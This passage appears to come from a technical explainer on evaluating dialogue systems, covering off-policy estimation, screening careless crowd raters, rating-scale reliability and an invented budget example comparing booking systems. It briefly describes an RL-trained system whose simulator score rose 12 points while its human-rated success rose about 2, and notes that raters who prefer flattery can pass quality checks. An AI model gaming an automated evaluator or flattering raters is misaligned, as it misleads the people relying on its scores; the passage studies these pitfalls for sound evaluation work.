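ENIGMA still has the underlying problem because it treats the whole conversation history as the situation. For logs from a single old system, the correct weight of a finished conversation is therefore exactly the product above. The estimate is usable because RoBERTa gives similar weights to similar conversations, which reduces the variance but can introduce bias.

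Jiang and colleagues had 20 people hold 100 conversations with each of 24 flight-booking systems, then estimated each system's score from conversations with the other 23. Their estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the human scores, compared with 0.63 for a method that simulates the customer. Among the better systems, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.39. For 29 open-domain chatbots, their estimates had a correlation of 0.92, but this fell to 0.52 when the logs excluded the systems most like the one being tested.

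That drop matters for systems trained on a metric, because RL can produce behaviour that no logged system has shown. The 24 booking systems also shared the same general design and differed mainly in settings and amount of training data. Jiang and colleagues chose not to use dialogues between two people as their logs, because human agents almost always book the right ticket and so provide few examples of failure. The critic that Lubis and colleagues trained on MultiWOZ had to learn from dialogues between two people. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful to a company that already has rated conversations with several similar systems and wants to test a small change.

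### Making human ratings repeatable

All these methods depend on human results, and paid workers can be careless. Ji and colleagues developed a check that does not require a correct answer for every rating. Each worker talked to six chatbots without knowing which was which. Five were real, and the sixth gave random replies with some words swapped. After each conversation, the worker rated seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting", on a scale from 0 to 100. Ji and colleagues kept only workers who rated the broken chatbot significantly lower than the others. They then adjusted each rating by subtracting the worker's average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that harsh and generous workers counted equally.

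They ran the whole experiment twice with ten chatbots. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed the check, and 139 of 248 passed in the second. The chatbots' overall scores correlated at 0.969 between the runs. Pairs of workers who passed typically agreed fairly well, while agreement among those who failed was close to random.

Even with a correlation this high, some comparisons were not repeatable. At the usual 5% threshold, the two runs led to the same conclusion about which chatbot was significantly better for 82% of pairs. Some chatbots were much better than others, which raises the correlation even if the order of similar ones changes. The check also removes only careless workers, so people who reliably prefer flattery would pass it and give the same misleading ranking twice.

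The form of the question also affects reliability. Sun and colleagues had three annotators judge replies from three user simulators. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.23 on a five-point scale, 0.35 on a three-point scale and 0.60 when annotators ranked the replies, although kappa values for different scales are only roughly comparable. Ranking is a good choice for similar systems, but it doesn't show how large the differences are.

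A yes-or-no question about success is too crude for agents that follow a company's rules. Evaluators can list a refusal required by policy as a separate survey answer, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues did. They can also repeat the test with separate groups of people, as the same study did, to see how much human results vary before attributing a difference between human and simulated results to the simulator.

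### Three systems on a fixed budget

Suppose a company uses booking system C and is considering replacing it with system A, which was trained by RL with a simulator, or system B, which was trained by imitation. The company can pay for 2,250 conversations, which would take about 250 hours at Ji and colleagues' average of 6.6 minutes each. All the numbers below are invented.

1. **Write down the decision rule.** The company will replace C only if a rival's lead has a margin of error that excludes zero, and if the rival makes no more false claims about bookings. A booking counts only if the database confirms it.
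2. **Save A's earlier version.** The test includes A₀, the version from just before RL, so that the company can see what the training did.
3. **Prepare new goals.** The team writes 2,000 goals that nobody used in training and gives every system the same database and no annotated dialogue state.
4. **Check the simulator.** It first ranks damaged versions of C, including one that recites every detail it finds. It passes, and then talks to all four versions about all 2,000 goals.
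5. **Collect the human conversations.** The team draws 300 goals at random. Each worker talks to all four versions about different goals, in random order, and to one broken chatbot. With 450 workers and a pass rate of two thirds, this leaves 1,200 usable conversations, or 300 per version. The team reassigns goals until people have tried each one with every version.
6. **Combine the scores.** The team calculates each lead with prediction-powered inference and checks the results with a permutation test.

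| Version | Simulator, other 1,700 goals | Simulator, 300 shared goals | People, 300 shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 87% | 66% |
| A₀ | 76% | 75% | 64% |
| B | 78% | 79% | 70% |
| C | 74% | 74% | 61% |

Human and simulated differences have a correlation of 0.5, so adding the simulator makes the 300 goals about as precise as 380 tested with people alone, and the best weight λ is about 0.54. B leads C by 9 points with people. In simulation, B leads by 5 points on the shared goals and 4 on the others, so the combined estimate is 9 + 0.54 × (4 − 5) = 8.5 points. The margin of error is about 6 points, or 7.4 after allowing for three comparisons between A, B and C. B's lead over C is therefore between 1 and 16 points.

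B also leads A, by an estimated 2.9 points, but this could easily be chance. Confirming a lead that small would take about 2,500 goals per system. A's estimated 5.5-point lead over C is also within its margin of error.

RL raised A's success by 12 points with the simulator but by 2 with people, where the margin of error is about 6 points. The simulator clearly overstated the gain, though the data can't show whether RL helped or harmed A. If B also passes the check for false claims, the company can replace C with B. The team should start any further training of A from A₀ and use a different simulator.
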